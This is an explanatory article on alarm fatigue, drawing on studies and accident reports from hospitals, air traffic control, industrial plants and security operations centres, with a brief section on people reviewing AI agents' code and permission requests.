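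*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers regard many of these short alarms as unwarranted. A short alarm can still be true, since a baby's oxygen can fall briefly and recover, but a nurse who arrives several minutes later will find nothing wrong. If staff respond as slowly as those on the Philadelphia wards, they could come to believe that even true alarms are false.

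### Overriding drug-safety alerts

Hospital software also warns doctors as they prescribe, for example if two drugs interact or the patient has a recorded allergy. A doctor who goes ahead anyway "overrides" the alert. Clinicians overrode more than 99% of drug alerts in the New York health centres that Ancker and colleagues studied.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The software may warn correctly that two drugs can interact, but the patient may have taken both safely for years, or the doctor may already have arranged blood tests to watch for the problem. A recorded allergy may have been an upset stomach. Sometimes every alternative is worse. Many of the New York alerts were repeats, and a doctor who made a sound decision the first time has no reason to change it when the alert reappears.

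The override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts warranted a change of prescription. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 alerts did. A doctor who overrides 980 of them, or 98%, may have made no mistakes, or may have accepted 20 alerts that didn't warrant a change and overridden all 20 that did. If the doctor overrides 995, at least 15 of those decisions must be wrong, because only five prescriptions changed. To find out which overrides were errors, someone has to review the patients' records, and preferably what happened to the patients afterwards.

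For the same reason, a lower override rate does not necessarily mean safer prescribing. A hospital could lower the rate by making overrides slow and tedious, which might lead doctors to abandon drugs their patients need.

### How many deaths do alarms cause?

In an alert to hospitals on 8 April 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, described 566 reported "alarm-related" deaths in the United States between January 2005 and June 2010. This is the most widely repeated figure, and it comes from a database of medical device problems kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates the devices.

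Sources also differ on the period in which the deaths occurred. The alert covers five and a half years, but the Joint Commission's press release on the same day referred to more than 560 deaths over four years. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, placed the 566 deaths between 2005 and 2008. The reported deaths work out to about 103 a year over the alert's period, or about 142 a year over four years.

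The alert also gave figures from the Joint Commission's own database of serious incidents. Between January 2009 and June 2012, it received 98 reports of alarm-related events, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. The remaining five led to extra care or a longer stay. The major contributing factors were:

- alarms that someone had inappropriately turned off (36 events)
- a missing or inadequate alarm system (30)
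- alarms that were not audible in all areas (25)
- improper alarm settings (21)

An event could have several causes, so these add up to more than 98. The alert also lists further factors and calls alarm fatigue the most common, but gives no number for it. Some of the other causes are unrelated to weakened attention, such as an alarm that was never installed or that can't be heard in the corridor. Others may result from fatigue, as when someone switches off a monitor that has been sounding all day.

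It would therefore be wrong to describe the 566 or the 80 as deaths from alarm fatigue. In a footnote to the alert, the Joint Commission warns against using its reports to judge how often such events happen or whether they are increasing, because reporting is mostly voluntary and covers only a small proportion of events. Industry experts also think the FDA's figure is too low. The true number of alarm-related deaths may be much higher than either count, but neither source can show how many of those deaths would have been prevented by better responses to alarms.

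Individual cases can show how a death happened, although investigators still have to infer what staff noticed. The alert describes a 60-year-old man with a head injury whose heart rate rose and blood oxygen fell in intensive care in 2010. The monitor sounded alarms, but staff didn't respond for an hour, until another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He died several days later. In another case made public that year, nobody on the unit recalled hearing repeated low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped. Drew and colleagues quote federal investigators, who took this as evidence that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. That may be right, but it's also possible that staff didn't recall the alarms because they couldn't hear them.

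### What the Joint Commission requires now

The Joint Commission made alarm safety a National Patient Safety Goal in 2014. In January 2026 it replaced the National Patient Safety Goals with National Performance Goals, though OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the change introduced no new requirements.

The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require a hospital to start by identifying its most important alarms. It must consider the views of its medical staff and departments, the risk to patients if nobody responds or the alarm malfunctions, its own record of incidents, published guidance, and whether an alarm is needed or just adds to noise and fatigue.

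The hospital must then have written policies for those alarms that cover suitable settings, when staff may disable an alarm or change its limits, who has the authority to do so, who monitors and responds, and how staff check that the alarm works and can be heard. The goal doesn't set a maximum number of alarms, a minimum share that must be actionable, or a response time.

Rules about who can change alarm limits may matter more than they seem to. In the 2015 Philadelphia study, a nurse needed a physician's order to change a child's limits. Such a rule prevents a tired nurse from silencing a useful warning, but it also means that a nurse who hears a badly set alarm all day cannot fix it alone.

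## Do pilots and air traffic controllers ignore false alerts?

Air traffic controllers leave many alerts unanswered, often because the aircraft are in no danger or the controllers have already dealt with the problem. A study of radar data from five control facilities found no cry-wolf effect. However, accident investigators have described controllers who missed true alerts or did not act on them. At Guam, the authorities had switched off an altitude warning to reduce false alarms, and it was still off when an airliner flew into a hill in 1997.

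### What the alerts are for

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to get closer than the rules allow. A minimum safe altitude warning signals that an aircraft is, or soon will be, too low for the terrain and buildings below it. Pilots have separate warnings in the cockpit. A ground proximity warning system gives a spoken warning when the aircraft is near the ground or sinking too fast, and a collision avoidance system instructs the pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

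Both of the controllers' alerts rely on prediction. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) explains that the software projects each aircraft's path a short time ahead and gives an alert if any projected position is too close to another aircraft or an obstacle. But the projection may not include what the pilot is about to do. Suppose two aircraft are heading for the same point and one is due to turn away in 12 seconds. The software projects both flying straight on, so it gives an alert even though the turn will prevent the conflict.

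Designers could avoid some of these false alarms by making the software predict less far ahead, but controllers would then have less time to respond to a real conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to notice the alert, decide what to do and speak to the pilot, and for the aircraft to change course.

They wrote their analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. They call an alert a "nuisance" if it is correct by the software's rules but gives the controller no useful information. That includes alerts about real conflicts that the controller is already resolving.

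### A search for the cry-wolf effect in radar data

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined the radar tracks of aircraft around 497 conflict alerts in en-route control, which handles aircraft flying between airports. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then visibly changed its path (which they counted as a response), how long the change took, and whether the aircraft came too close together.

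About 47% of the alerts were false, and the share differed between facilities. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that false alerts weakened controllers' responses. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to fewer true alerts or respond later, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

The controllers were directing real aircraft, so the result is better evidence about air traffic control than an experiment with students could be. But a comparison of five facilities with only about 260 true alerts, or roughly 50 per facility, can easily miss a modest effect. And if false alerts had slowed controllers equally at all five, the comparison would not have shown it.

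A delay as short as the one Dixon and colleagues measured in the laboratory, about 1.3 seconds, would also probably not show up in radar tracks, because en-route radar updates an aircraft's position only every 12 seconds. It would matter much less to a controller who has at least 20 seconds than to a student pressing a key.

Wickens and colleagues call the early responses desirable, since controllers who look for conflicts themselves don't need to wait for the software. But false alarms can also reduce people's reliance on an alarm, so controllers may act early partly because they don't depend on the alerts. The study can't show whether false alerts taught them to work that way, and watching traffic is their job in any case.

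### Why most alerts get no answer

The FAA requested the analysis in 2006, after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna. In both cases, controllers seemed to have missed an alert or failed to respond to it properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues matched alerts to recordings of controllers' radio and telephone calls from the five minutes before and after each alert. They counted any call that addressed the danger as a response.

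| Alert | Number examined | No response | Aircraft on special flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 231 | 62% | 52% |
| Conflict alert, near airports | 376 | 44% | 43% |
| Altitude warning, en route | 46 | 91% | 85% |
| Altitude warning, near airports | 132 | 61% | 13% |

The special flights in the last column include military aircraft in airspace reserved for them, training flights, and helicopters whose pilots had already agreed a route with the controller. Two fighters flying in formation will set off a conflict alert and may keep it going for much of the flight, but the controller has no reason to call them. The last column covers all the aircraft in the sample, so it doesn't show exactly how many unanswered alerts came from special flights.

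Many other alerts ended before a response could have made a difference. About 31% of en-route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, and 36% of those near airports lasted 15 seconds or less. In some cases a controller had probably already told a pilot to turn, and the software had not yet detected the turn. The recordings also missed conversations between controllers sitting next to each other, so controllers may have responded to some alerts that seem unanswered.

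Controllers responded to 394 aircraft in connection with a conflict alert, and for 67% of those aircraft they did so before the alert appeared. Controllers who first responded after the alert took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about nearby traffic. Allendoerfer and colleagues think these controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, which is plausible because the alerts appear well before many of the conflicts would become urgent. In a laboratory, such a long delay might look like a severe cry-wolf effect.

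The recordings also show that radar tracks can miss controllers' responses. Of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 91% received a traffic advisory or a more urgent safety alert, but only about a third received an instruction that could change their path. When a controller tells a pilot to look out for another aircraft, neither aircraft has to change its path, so the radar study would have counted many such cases as non-responses.

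Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that as many as 87% of en-route conflict alerts and 81% of those near airports were unnecessary. The en-route figure appears to combine the 62% of alerts that got no response with 67% of the remaining 38%, assuming that an alert is unnecessary if the controller has already acted. The estimate can be so much higher than the 47% in the radar study because an alert about a real conflict is true even if the controller already knows about it.

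The FAA estimate is less certain than it looks. The researchers mostly chose the sectors and hours with the most alerts at each facility, where unnecessary alerts may be more common than usual. They also counted an unanswered alert as a nuisance if the aircraft stayed far enough apart, even if a controller had overlooked a dangerous situation and a pilot happened to turn away in time.

None of the 2,053 alerts in the wider sample led to a recorded breach of the separation rules. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warn that so many unnecessary alerts desensitise controllers. They based this warning on research in other fields and did not measure desensitisation themselves. The radar study published two years later did not find the effect they expected.

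### What accident investigations add

Between 2002 and 2006, US accident investigators at the NTSB examined 11 accidents in which they concluded that controllers had missed an alert or had not acted on it appropriately. This is consistent with the FAA's finding that no alert in its sample led to a breach, because that sample was far too small to contain many such events.

The FAA collected about 48,000 alerts from 22 facilities over roughly a week at each. At that rate, these facilities alone would produce about ten million alerts in four years. The true number would be higher because the FAA counted only two hours a day at the en-route centres. If 11 alerts in ten million precede an accident of this kind, a sample of 2,053 would almost never include one of them. Controllers can therefore handle nearly all alerts well and still occasionally miss one with terrible results.

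The accidents don't show that false alarms caused the missed alerts. Some tower controllers received no audible alert for aircraft under their control because of how staff had set up the equipment. A controller can also miss an alert because the speaker is too far away or other information covers the alert on the screen. To blame false alarms, investigators would need evidence that the controller noticed the alert and dismissed it, or had stopped noticing such alerts after hearing too many.

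The evidence is clearer that people sometimes try to get rid of an irritating alert. In the 1990s, accident investigators found that someone at an FAA facility had muffled the speaker for altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. The sound may have been as much a problem as the number of false alarms. In 2006, controllers complained that the alerts on a newer system were too loud even at the lowest volume.

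### The warning that was switched off at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into high ground about three miles from the airport while approaching Guam in the rain at night. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) gives the probable cause as the captain's poor briefing and handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor him effectively. It lists the FAA's decision to switch off the altitude warning system as a contributing factor.

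The system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar site. To reduce nuisance warnings, the FAA developed software that blocked all warnings within 54 nautical miles, leaving only a ring one nautical mile wide at the edge. The block was meant to be temporary, but it took effect in February 1995 and was still in place when the aircraft crashed two and a half years later. The FAA could not explain to investigators the specific reasons for the change.

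A July 1995 FAA evaluation recorded that the warning was off, but only as a point of information that required no action. The next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it. After the crash, the FAA adjusted the system's settings to reduce false alerts and restored it in 17 days. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, which suggests that the FAA could have kept the warning on without an unmanageable number of alarms.

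Switching off an alarm can do more damage than the cry-wolf effect. A controller who ignores nine warnings out of ten may still act on the one that matters, but nobody can act on a warning that never appears. Switching it off also affects every controller at the facility, including those who would have checked each warning.

It is harder to say how much the warning would have helped flight 801. The radar controller had already told the crew to switch to the tower's frequency, so he could no longer speak to them directly. He told investigators that he did not follow the rest of the approach because he had other duties. A separate radar display, on which warnings were still active, showed a visual alert only six seconds before the crash. An earlier, audible warning might have drawn his attention, but he would still have had to contact the tower in time for someone there to warn the pilots.

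An alert is most valuable in a case like this, because the controller was not watching the aircraft. The FAA recordings and the radar study mostly cover situations that controllers handled safely, often before any alert, so they provide little evidence about how a controller with a long history of false alerts responds when an alert is the first sign of danger.

### The warnings in the cockpit

The pilots of flight 801 also received warnings from their own ground proximity system. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), the system called out "five hundred" feet about 26 seconds before impact, and the flight engineer responded in astonishment, but the descent continued. About 12 seconds before impact, it announced that the aircraft had reached the minimum height set for the approach, and nobody discussed it. Three seconds later it warned that the aircraft was sinking too fast.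 The first officer answered, "sink rate okay".

The first officer called for the crew to abandon the landing about six seconds before impact, and the captain began to do so two seconds later. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground by about 450 feet if the captain had started to climb 12 seconds before impact.

The NTSB explained the crew's behaviour by noting that the captain was tired, had expected to see the runway, and was confused about whether a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway was working. It did not attribute the crew's response to earlier false warnings, although the response looks like a cry-wolf effect. People can disregard a true alarm because it conflicts with what they believe is happening, even if they have no general reason to distrust the alarm.

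### Nearly every alert false

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined a much less reliable system in West African upper airspace. The system gave 315 short-term conflict alerts, the last automatic warning before a possible collision, between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the records and judged 313 of the alerts false, so the PPV was about 0.6%.

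Most of these false alerts occurred because the system displayed one aircraft as two. The system combines radar with position reports that aircraft broadcast, and it sometimes failed to match both signals to the same aircraft. It then showed two aircraft with no distance between them and gave an alert. This accounted for 229 of the 315 alerts. Another 29 came from false positions where there was no real aircraft. Many of the others occurred because controllers had closed an aircraft's flight record just before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

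In a survey of 26 controllers, about 73% said they usually analysed such an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they simply inhibited it. Diack and colleagues report that those who inhibited the alerts did so because there were so many. But the system gave slightly less than one alert a day across the whole airspace, so the total can hardly have overwhelmed anyone. Mistrust is a more likely explanation, though several alerts could have come close together on a busy day.

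Perhaps more surprisingly, most controllers said they still checked the alerts. A controller who examined every alert would have found a true one only about once every five or six months. Students in the Berlin experiments also checked alarms that were probably false, but the controllers' alerts had a far lower PPV and their work lasted for months. However, the researchers did not observe what the controllers did, and some controllers may not have wanted to admit that they dismissed a safety alert.

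No incident occurred during those 11 months. The controllers also had other, more accurate alerts that warned of conflicts earlier, so they could ignore the unreliable one without losing all automatic protection. Ignoring it would be much more dangerous at a facility that had no other alerts.

### Alerts that people must act on

A rule can keep people responding to alerts they don't believe. In one conversation that the FAA researchers transcribed, a pilot asked why he got low-altitude alerts when he flew an approach exactly as published. The controller replied that someone had set the wrong safe altitudes in the software, but that controllers were "required to give" the alert. He didn't know whether anyone would fix the problem. Because of the rule, he couldn't ignore the false alerts and had to pass them on to the pilot, who could learn to distrust them too.

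Collision avoidance systems in the cockpit give pilots commands such as "climb, climb". Allendoerfer and colleagues note that procedures and training establish when pilots must follow these commands and when they have more leeway.

The cost rule described earlier helps explain the duty to obey. A needless climb takes some time and fuel and may disrupt other traffic, while a collision can kill everyone on both aircraft, so obeying is worthwhile even if only a small share of commands are true. Checking first is a poor alternative because the pilot has only seconds and may not be able to see the other aircraft or judge its path by eye.

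Pilots also have a reason to obey that a single operator with an alarm doesn't have, because each pilot's safety can depend partly on what the other does. If both aircraft have compatible systems, the systems coordinate their commands so that one pilot climbs and the other descends. If each pilot obeyed 90% of commands, independently of the other, both would obey in only 81% of encounters. One pilot's climb may be enough if the other aircraft flies straight on, but not if the other pilot climbs too.

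Two aircraft collided in this way over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, and they kept descending after their collision avoidance system commanded them to climb. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, were obeying their own system's command to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Russian crew had to choose between two contradictory instructions, and they had not dismissed the command to climb as a false alarm. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the collision avoidance system over the controller.

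## Why do operators in industrial control rooms miss or disable alarms?

Operators in control rooms can miss alarms because a single fault may set off hundreds of them within minutes, more than anyone can read. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Even an operator who trusted every alarm would miss some during a flood, so this is not a cry-wolf effect. When alarms are always on, or keep sounding for no good reason, operators stop noticing them or somebody switches them off.

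### How a plant comes to have thousands of alarms

Until about the mid-1980s, an alarm in a chemical plant or power station was a light and a horn wired to a panel. Wiring cost money and panels had limited room, so engineers who wanted a new alarm often had to give up an old one. Then plants moved to computerised control, and an engineer could add an alarm by typing in a limit. Some installers put alarms at 20% and 80% of every measurement's range out of habit. Safety reviews led to more alarms, and operating mistakes usually did too. Meanwhile, a few screens replaced panels that had covered several square yards, so operators could see only part of the plant at a time.

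Operators can hear alarms often even if each one seldom sounds. If a plant has 3,000 alarms and each goes off once a month for a trivial reason, the operators will hear 100 a day, or one about every 14 minutes. They can probably cope with that, because the alarms arrive one at a time.

A real fault sets off many alarms at once because the parts of a plant are connected. If a pump stops, the flow downstream drops, the tank feeding the pump fills up, the tank it supplies runs low, and any equipment the flow was cooling gets hot. Many of these measurements have two alarms, an early warning and one closer to danger. One broken pump can therefore cause a dozen alarms, all of them true, and a power failure that stops 20 pumps can cause hundreds.

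| Problem | What the operator faces | Could it happen if every alarm were true? | What happens to an important alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or repeating alarms | the same alarms for hours or days | yes | it doesn't stand out |
| Alarm flood | hundreds of alarms in minutes | yes | the operator has no time to find it |
| Disabled alarm | silence | yes, if the alarms are trivial | it never appears |

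### Alarms that stay on

A standing alarm stays on for hours or days, often because a sensor is broken or the equipment is shut down for repair. A repeating alarm switches on and off as a measurement hovers around its limit, much as the faulty track circuits did in Washington. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, guidance for the oil and gas industry, advises operators should not have to work at a panel where some alarms are permanently displayed or go off very often.

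The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes an audit of the rig seven months earlier for BP, the oil company that had hired it. The fire and gas panel in the drillers' cabin was showing a fire alarm, several faults and an override. The driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know about the faults, which had made the detection system inoperable.

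The crew may have stopped noticing a panel that was always lit. But the auditors also found problems with the crew's training, so perhaps nobody had taught them what the display meant.

### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people, none of them seriously. An electrical storm had disrupted the plant that morning. For several hours afterwards, liquid flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The excess liquid eventually reached the pipes that carry waste gas to be burned off, and one of them broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and caught fire.

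The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident and reported that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Students in the Berlin experiments needed about eight seconds to check an alarm on the same screen. At that speed, checking 275 alarms would take about 37 minutes, and the two operators had at most 22 minutes between them.

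Some of the 275 alarms were probably of little use, but operators would have had just as many to handle if all of them had been true. Operators can therefore miss alarms during a flood because they are overloaded, even if they trust every alarm.

True alarms in a flood also give the operator less information than their number suggests. If one failed pump causes 12 alarms, the operator needs only the one that reports the failure, because the other 11 mostly report its consequences. An alarm about a second, unrelated fault would be valuable, but it would look much like the rest.

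It is uncertain whether fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* says that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but it also lists other failures. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences and had not maintained its equipment properly. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and the screens gave no overview of the process. With a good overview, the operators might have noticed, even without the alarms, that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it.

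### How many alarms can an operator handle?

*Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reported the results of a survey, carried out for HSE, of alarm management in chemical and power plants. It said that operators had missed critical events because of poor alarm systems, and that this had contributed to several major accidents. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the full report on the survey concluded that the problems at the Milford Haven refinery were widespread in industry and preventable. A survey can show that many plants have too many alarms, but not how often operators miss something important as a result.

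Two documents now provide the usual benchmarks. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard. EEMUA 191 rates the average number of alarms that one operator receives in normal running as follows:

| Average rate per operator | EEMUA 191's rating |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | very likely to be unacceptable |
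| One every two minutes | likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | very likely to be acceptable |

The guide rates fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as definitely excessive. ISA-18.2 has similar figures. It rates about 150 alarms a day as very likely to be acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in one. At Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 times the flood threshold, though two operators shared them.

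These figures are rules of thumb based largely on industrial experience. Companies in an industry consortium supplied data for the EEMUA guide, and its ratings are judgements about what operators can reasonably do. The ratings don't mark a point where performance collapses, so an operator who can handle 10 alarms in ten minutes won't necessarily fail at 12.

The threshold of ten alarms may even be too high. It allows a minute for each one, but an operator may have to find the cause, call someone in the plant and wait for them to close a valve by hand. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that operators have time to respond before the plant's condition escalates. By that standard, the acceptable number depends on what each alarm requires, and two alarms that each need a quarter of an hour may be harder to handle than ten that need only a glance.

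A plant can also have an acceptable average alarm rate despite a flood of alarms. The benchmark for normal running is one alarm every ten minutes, or 1,008 a week for each operator. Suppose an operator receives 275 alarms in 11 minutes on Tuesday and another 700 spread over the rest of the week. The total is 975, so the plant meets the benchmark even though the operator was overwhelmed on Tuesday. A plant therefore needs to measure its worst ten minutes as well as its average.

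The Washington Metro control centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. If a single controller had received them all, that rate would have fallen between "over-demanding" and "unacceptable" on the same benchmarks, even without counting other kinds of alarm.

### Shelving an alarm and switching it off

When a broken sensor sets off an alarm every minute, the operator has good reason to silence it. ISA-18.2 allows the operator to shelve the alarm, which hides it for a limited time before the control system restores it. The system shows the next shift which alarms are shelved and logs who shelved each one and when.

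Taking an alarm out of service is a different step, usually done for maintenance. The alarm doesn't return on its own, so somebody has to authorise the change, record the reason and restore the alarm when the work is finished. A plant may also suppress alarms by design, for instance by programming the system to hide a low-flow alarm when the pump is deliberately turned off.

Switching off an alarm outside these rules is dangerous. Someone might change its limit so that it can never sound, or set it to a mode that keeps it silent until someone remembers to change it back. If nobody records the change, an operator on a later shift can't tell the disabled alarm from one that is silent because all is well. Even a recorded change can outlast its purpose, as the supposedly temporary block on the altitude warning at Guam did.

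Shelving doesn't remove this danger completely. If an alarm returns after eight hours and every shift shelves it again, it is permanently off in practice. But unlike quietly disabling the alarm, this leaves a record of 21 shelvings a week in the log, which gives a manager a reason to have the sensor repaired.

### The inhibited alarms on Deepwater Horizon

Gas and oil escaped from a well that the Deepwater Horizon crew was closing up, and the explosion that followed killed 11 people. Gas detectors around the rig reported to panels on the bridge, in the engine control room and in the drillers' cabin. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the people at those panels were supposed to acknowledge an alarm and send someone to investigate. They also had to manually sound the general alarm that warned everyone on board.

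Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the crew routinely set a number of detectors to "inhibited", which meant that they still reported gas to the control panel but no alarm sounded. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that when Williams asked about the settings in 2009, he was told they were meant to keep false alarms from waking the crew. He thought an alarm would probably have sounded before the explosion if the system had been fully working.

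Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that the company produced statements from crew members who had heard alarms and released part of an April 2010 inspection report, which found no gas detectors inhibited or faulty except those being serviced.

The two sides may have been describing different parts of the alarm system. Claims Journal (2010) reports that Williams said the *general* alarm was inhibited. An inspector could find every detector working even if the link to the general alarm was off. Crew members could also have heard alarms on the control panels or from detectors that nobody had inhibited.

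It is hard to see from the Coast Guard's account how a false detector reading could have woken people in their cabins if somebody always had to sound the general alarm by hand. Perhaps the system could have sounded the alarm automatically, and the crew had to do it by hand because of the inhibition. The trade publication gCaptain similarly argues in its *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* that the inhibited detectors worked as designed but would not set off the general alarm.

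Whatever the settings were, the officer on watch on the bridge knew of multiple gas alarms before the first explosion. She could have sounded the general alarm or shut down the engines, which were a possible source of ignition. She sounded the alarm only after the explosions, and nobody on the bridge shut down the engines. She testified that she had not been trained to do so and knew of no procedure that required it. The National Academies' *Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2012) likewise found the rig's alarms, procedures and training insufficient for timely action.

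Shutting down the engines was not an obvious choice either, because they powered the thrusters that held the rig above the well. If the rig had drifted, it could have damaged its connection to the well. For this reason, the gas detectors in the engine-room air inlets did not stop the engines automatically. Of the rig's 27 combustible gas detectors, 13 triggered automatic responses, such as cutting ventilation and power to the affected area, and the other 14 only gave an alarm. Anyone who had to decide how to respond needed to know in advance how much gas justified risking the well.

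The rig's crew also broke the company's procedures by not sounding the general alarm after two detectors had activated. The Coast Guard suggests that this may have been because BP and Transocean executives were visiting. That is speculation, but people can hold back from sounding an alarm even when they don't doubt that the danger is real.

A working general alarm probably would not have saved the 11 who died. Seven were last seen on or near the drill floor, where the crew already knew they were losing control of the well and had telephoned the bridge to say so. The other four were in the mud pump room, and an earlier warning might have helped them more. The official reports differ in emphasis. The Coast Guard lists the bypassed gas alarms among the failures that made it harder to prevent or limit the disaster. The *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011), by the Maritime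 Administrator of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, attributes the accident to the loss of control of the well, including the crew's failure to react to multiple signs of it.

Inhibiting the alarm was reasonable, because a false general alarm at 3 a.m. could wake most of the 126 people on board, and tired drillers make mistakes. But it meant that people in their cabins depended on someone on the bridge to judge the danger and act within minutes, and that person had no clear rule for doing so.

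The crew had also bypassed an automatic safety system. The panel that controlled the blowout preventer, the device for sealing the well, sat in an enclosure kept at higher pressure to keep gas out. If the pressure fell, the system was meant to cut the power so that the electrical equipment could not ignite any gas that entered. Opening the panel's doors could also trigger the cut-off, so the crew left the system in bypass to avoid needless shutdowns. A crew member had said it had been that way for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass". By then the bypass was normal on the rig, and a new crew member would have had little reason to see it as a disabled safety system.

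## Does the same happen when people review flags and requests from software?

It seems to, though the evidence is weaker than for alarms. Security analysts say they receive more alerts than they can investigate, and programmers approve more AI-written code as they gain experience reviewing it. But researchers have seldom measured whether the items people let through were dangerous, so it is hard to tell fatigue from justified trust.

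### Ignoring an alert and approving a request

A security analyst reads alerts about possible break-ins to a computer network. A programmer may review code from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. Someone using such an agent decides whether it may delete a file or run a command. All three must judge each item in a long stream, though few of the items are dangerous.

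The jobs differ in what happens when the person stops paying attention:

| Item | If the person does nothing | If the person approves or dismisses it carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| Security alert | a real attack continues | a real attack continues |
| Code from an AI agent | the code waits | a defect can enter the software |
| Permission request from an agent | the agent waits | a harmful action goes ahead |

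An analyst with too many alerts can ignore some, as a nurse can ignore alarms. But a software agent stops working when it gets no answer, so a person with too many requests is under pressure to approve them. People also come to distrust a detector after many false alarms, whereas they come to trust an agent after many harmless requests. In both cases they have less reason to check the next item, but carelessly approving a harmful request causes harm that would not have happened if the person had done nothing.

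### Where the 99% figure comes from

Large organisations employ analysts in security operations centres to watch their networks for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 of these analysts and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often reported an attack when there was none, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

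The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false positives. From the interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match a rule but have a harmless explanation. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep, so the alarm is accurate but requires no action. The interviews also included a clear case of false alarms, in which a customer sold a product called a drop table. Because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

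Later papers have treated the estimate as a measurement. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that empirical studies report false positive rates approaching 99%. But the survey respondents gave very different figures. One said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

True attacks can be much rarer than that. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a literature survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), cites measurements from one large centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack.

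Missing one of these alerts can do serious damage. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of customers' card data from Target, an American retailer. A new detection tool flagged the attackers' software, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. The researchers, who did not investigate the breach themselves, suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm.

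Analysts can also add to the number of alarms. An engineer at a centre that monitors networks for other companies said that most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they report a lot of them. This is the same fail-safe approach that designers take, and it leaves the customer to sort the alarms.

### How many alerts does nobody investigate?

Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts that nobody makes a decision about. Figures for it still come mainly from what people report in surveys. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security company, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them, or about 3,000. The respondents also said that 83% of alerts were false positives, so mistrust and overload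 could both explain why alerts went uninvestigated.

If a team of this size left a random 67% of its alerts uninvestigated, and one alert in 10,000 was a true attack, it would miss a true alert about every three days. In practice, analysts look first at the alerts that seem most serious, so they should do better, but how much better depends on how well the severity ratings distinguish true attacks from false alarms.

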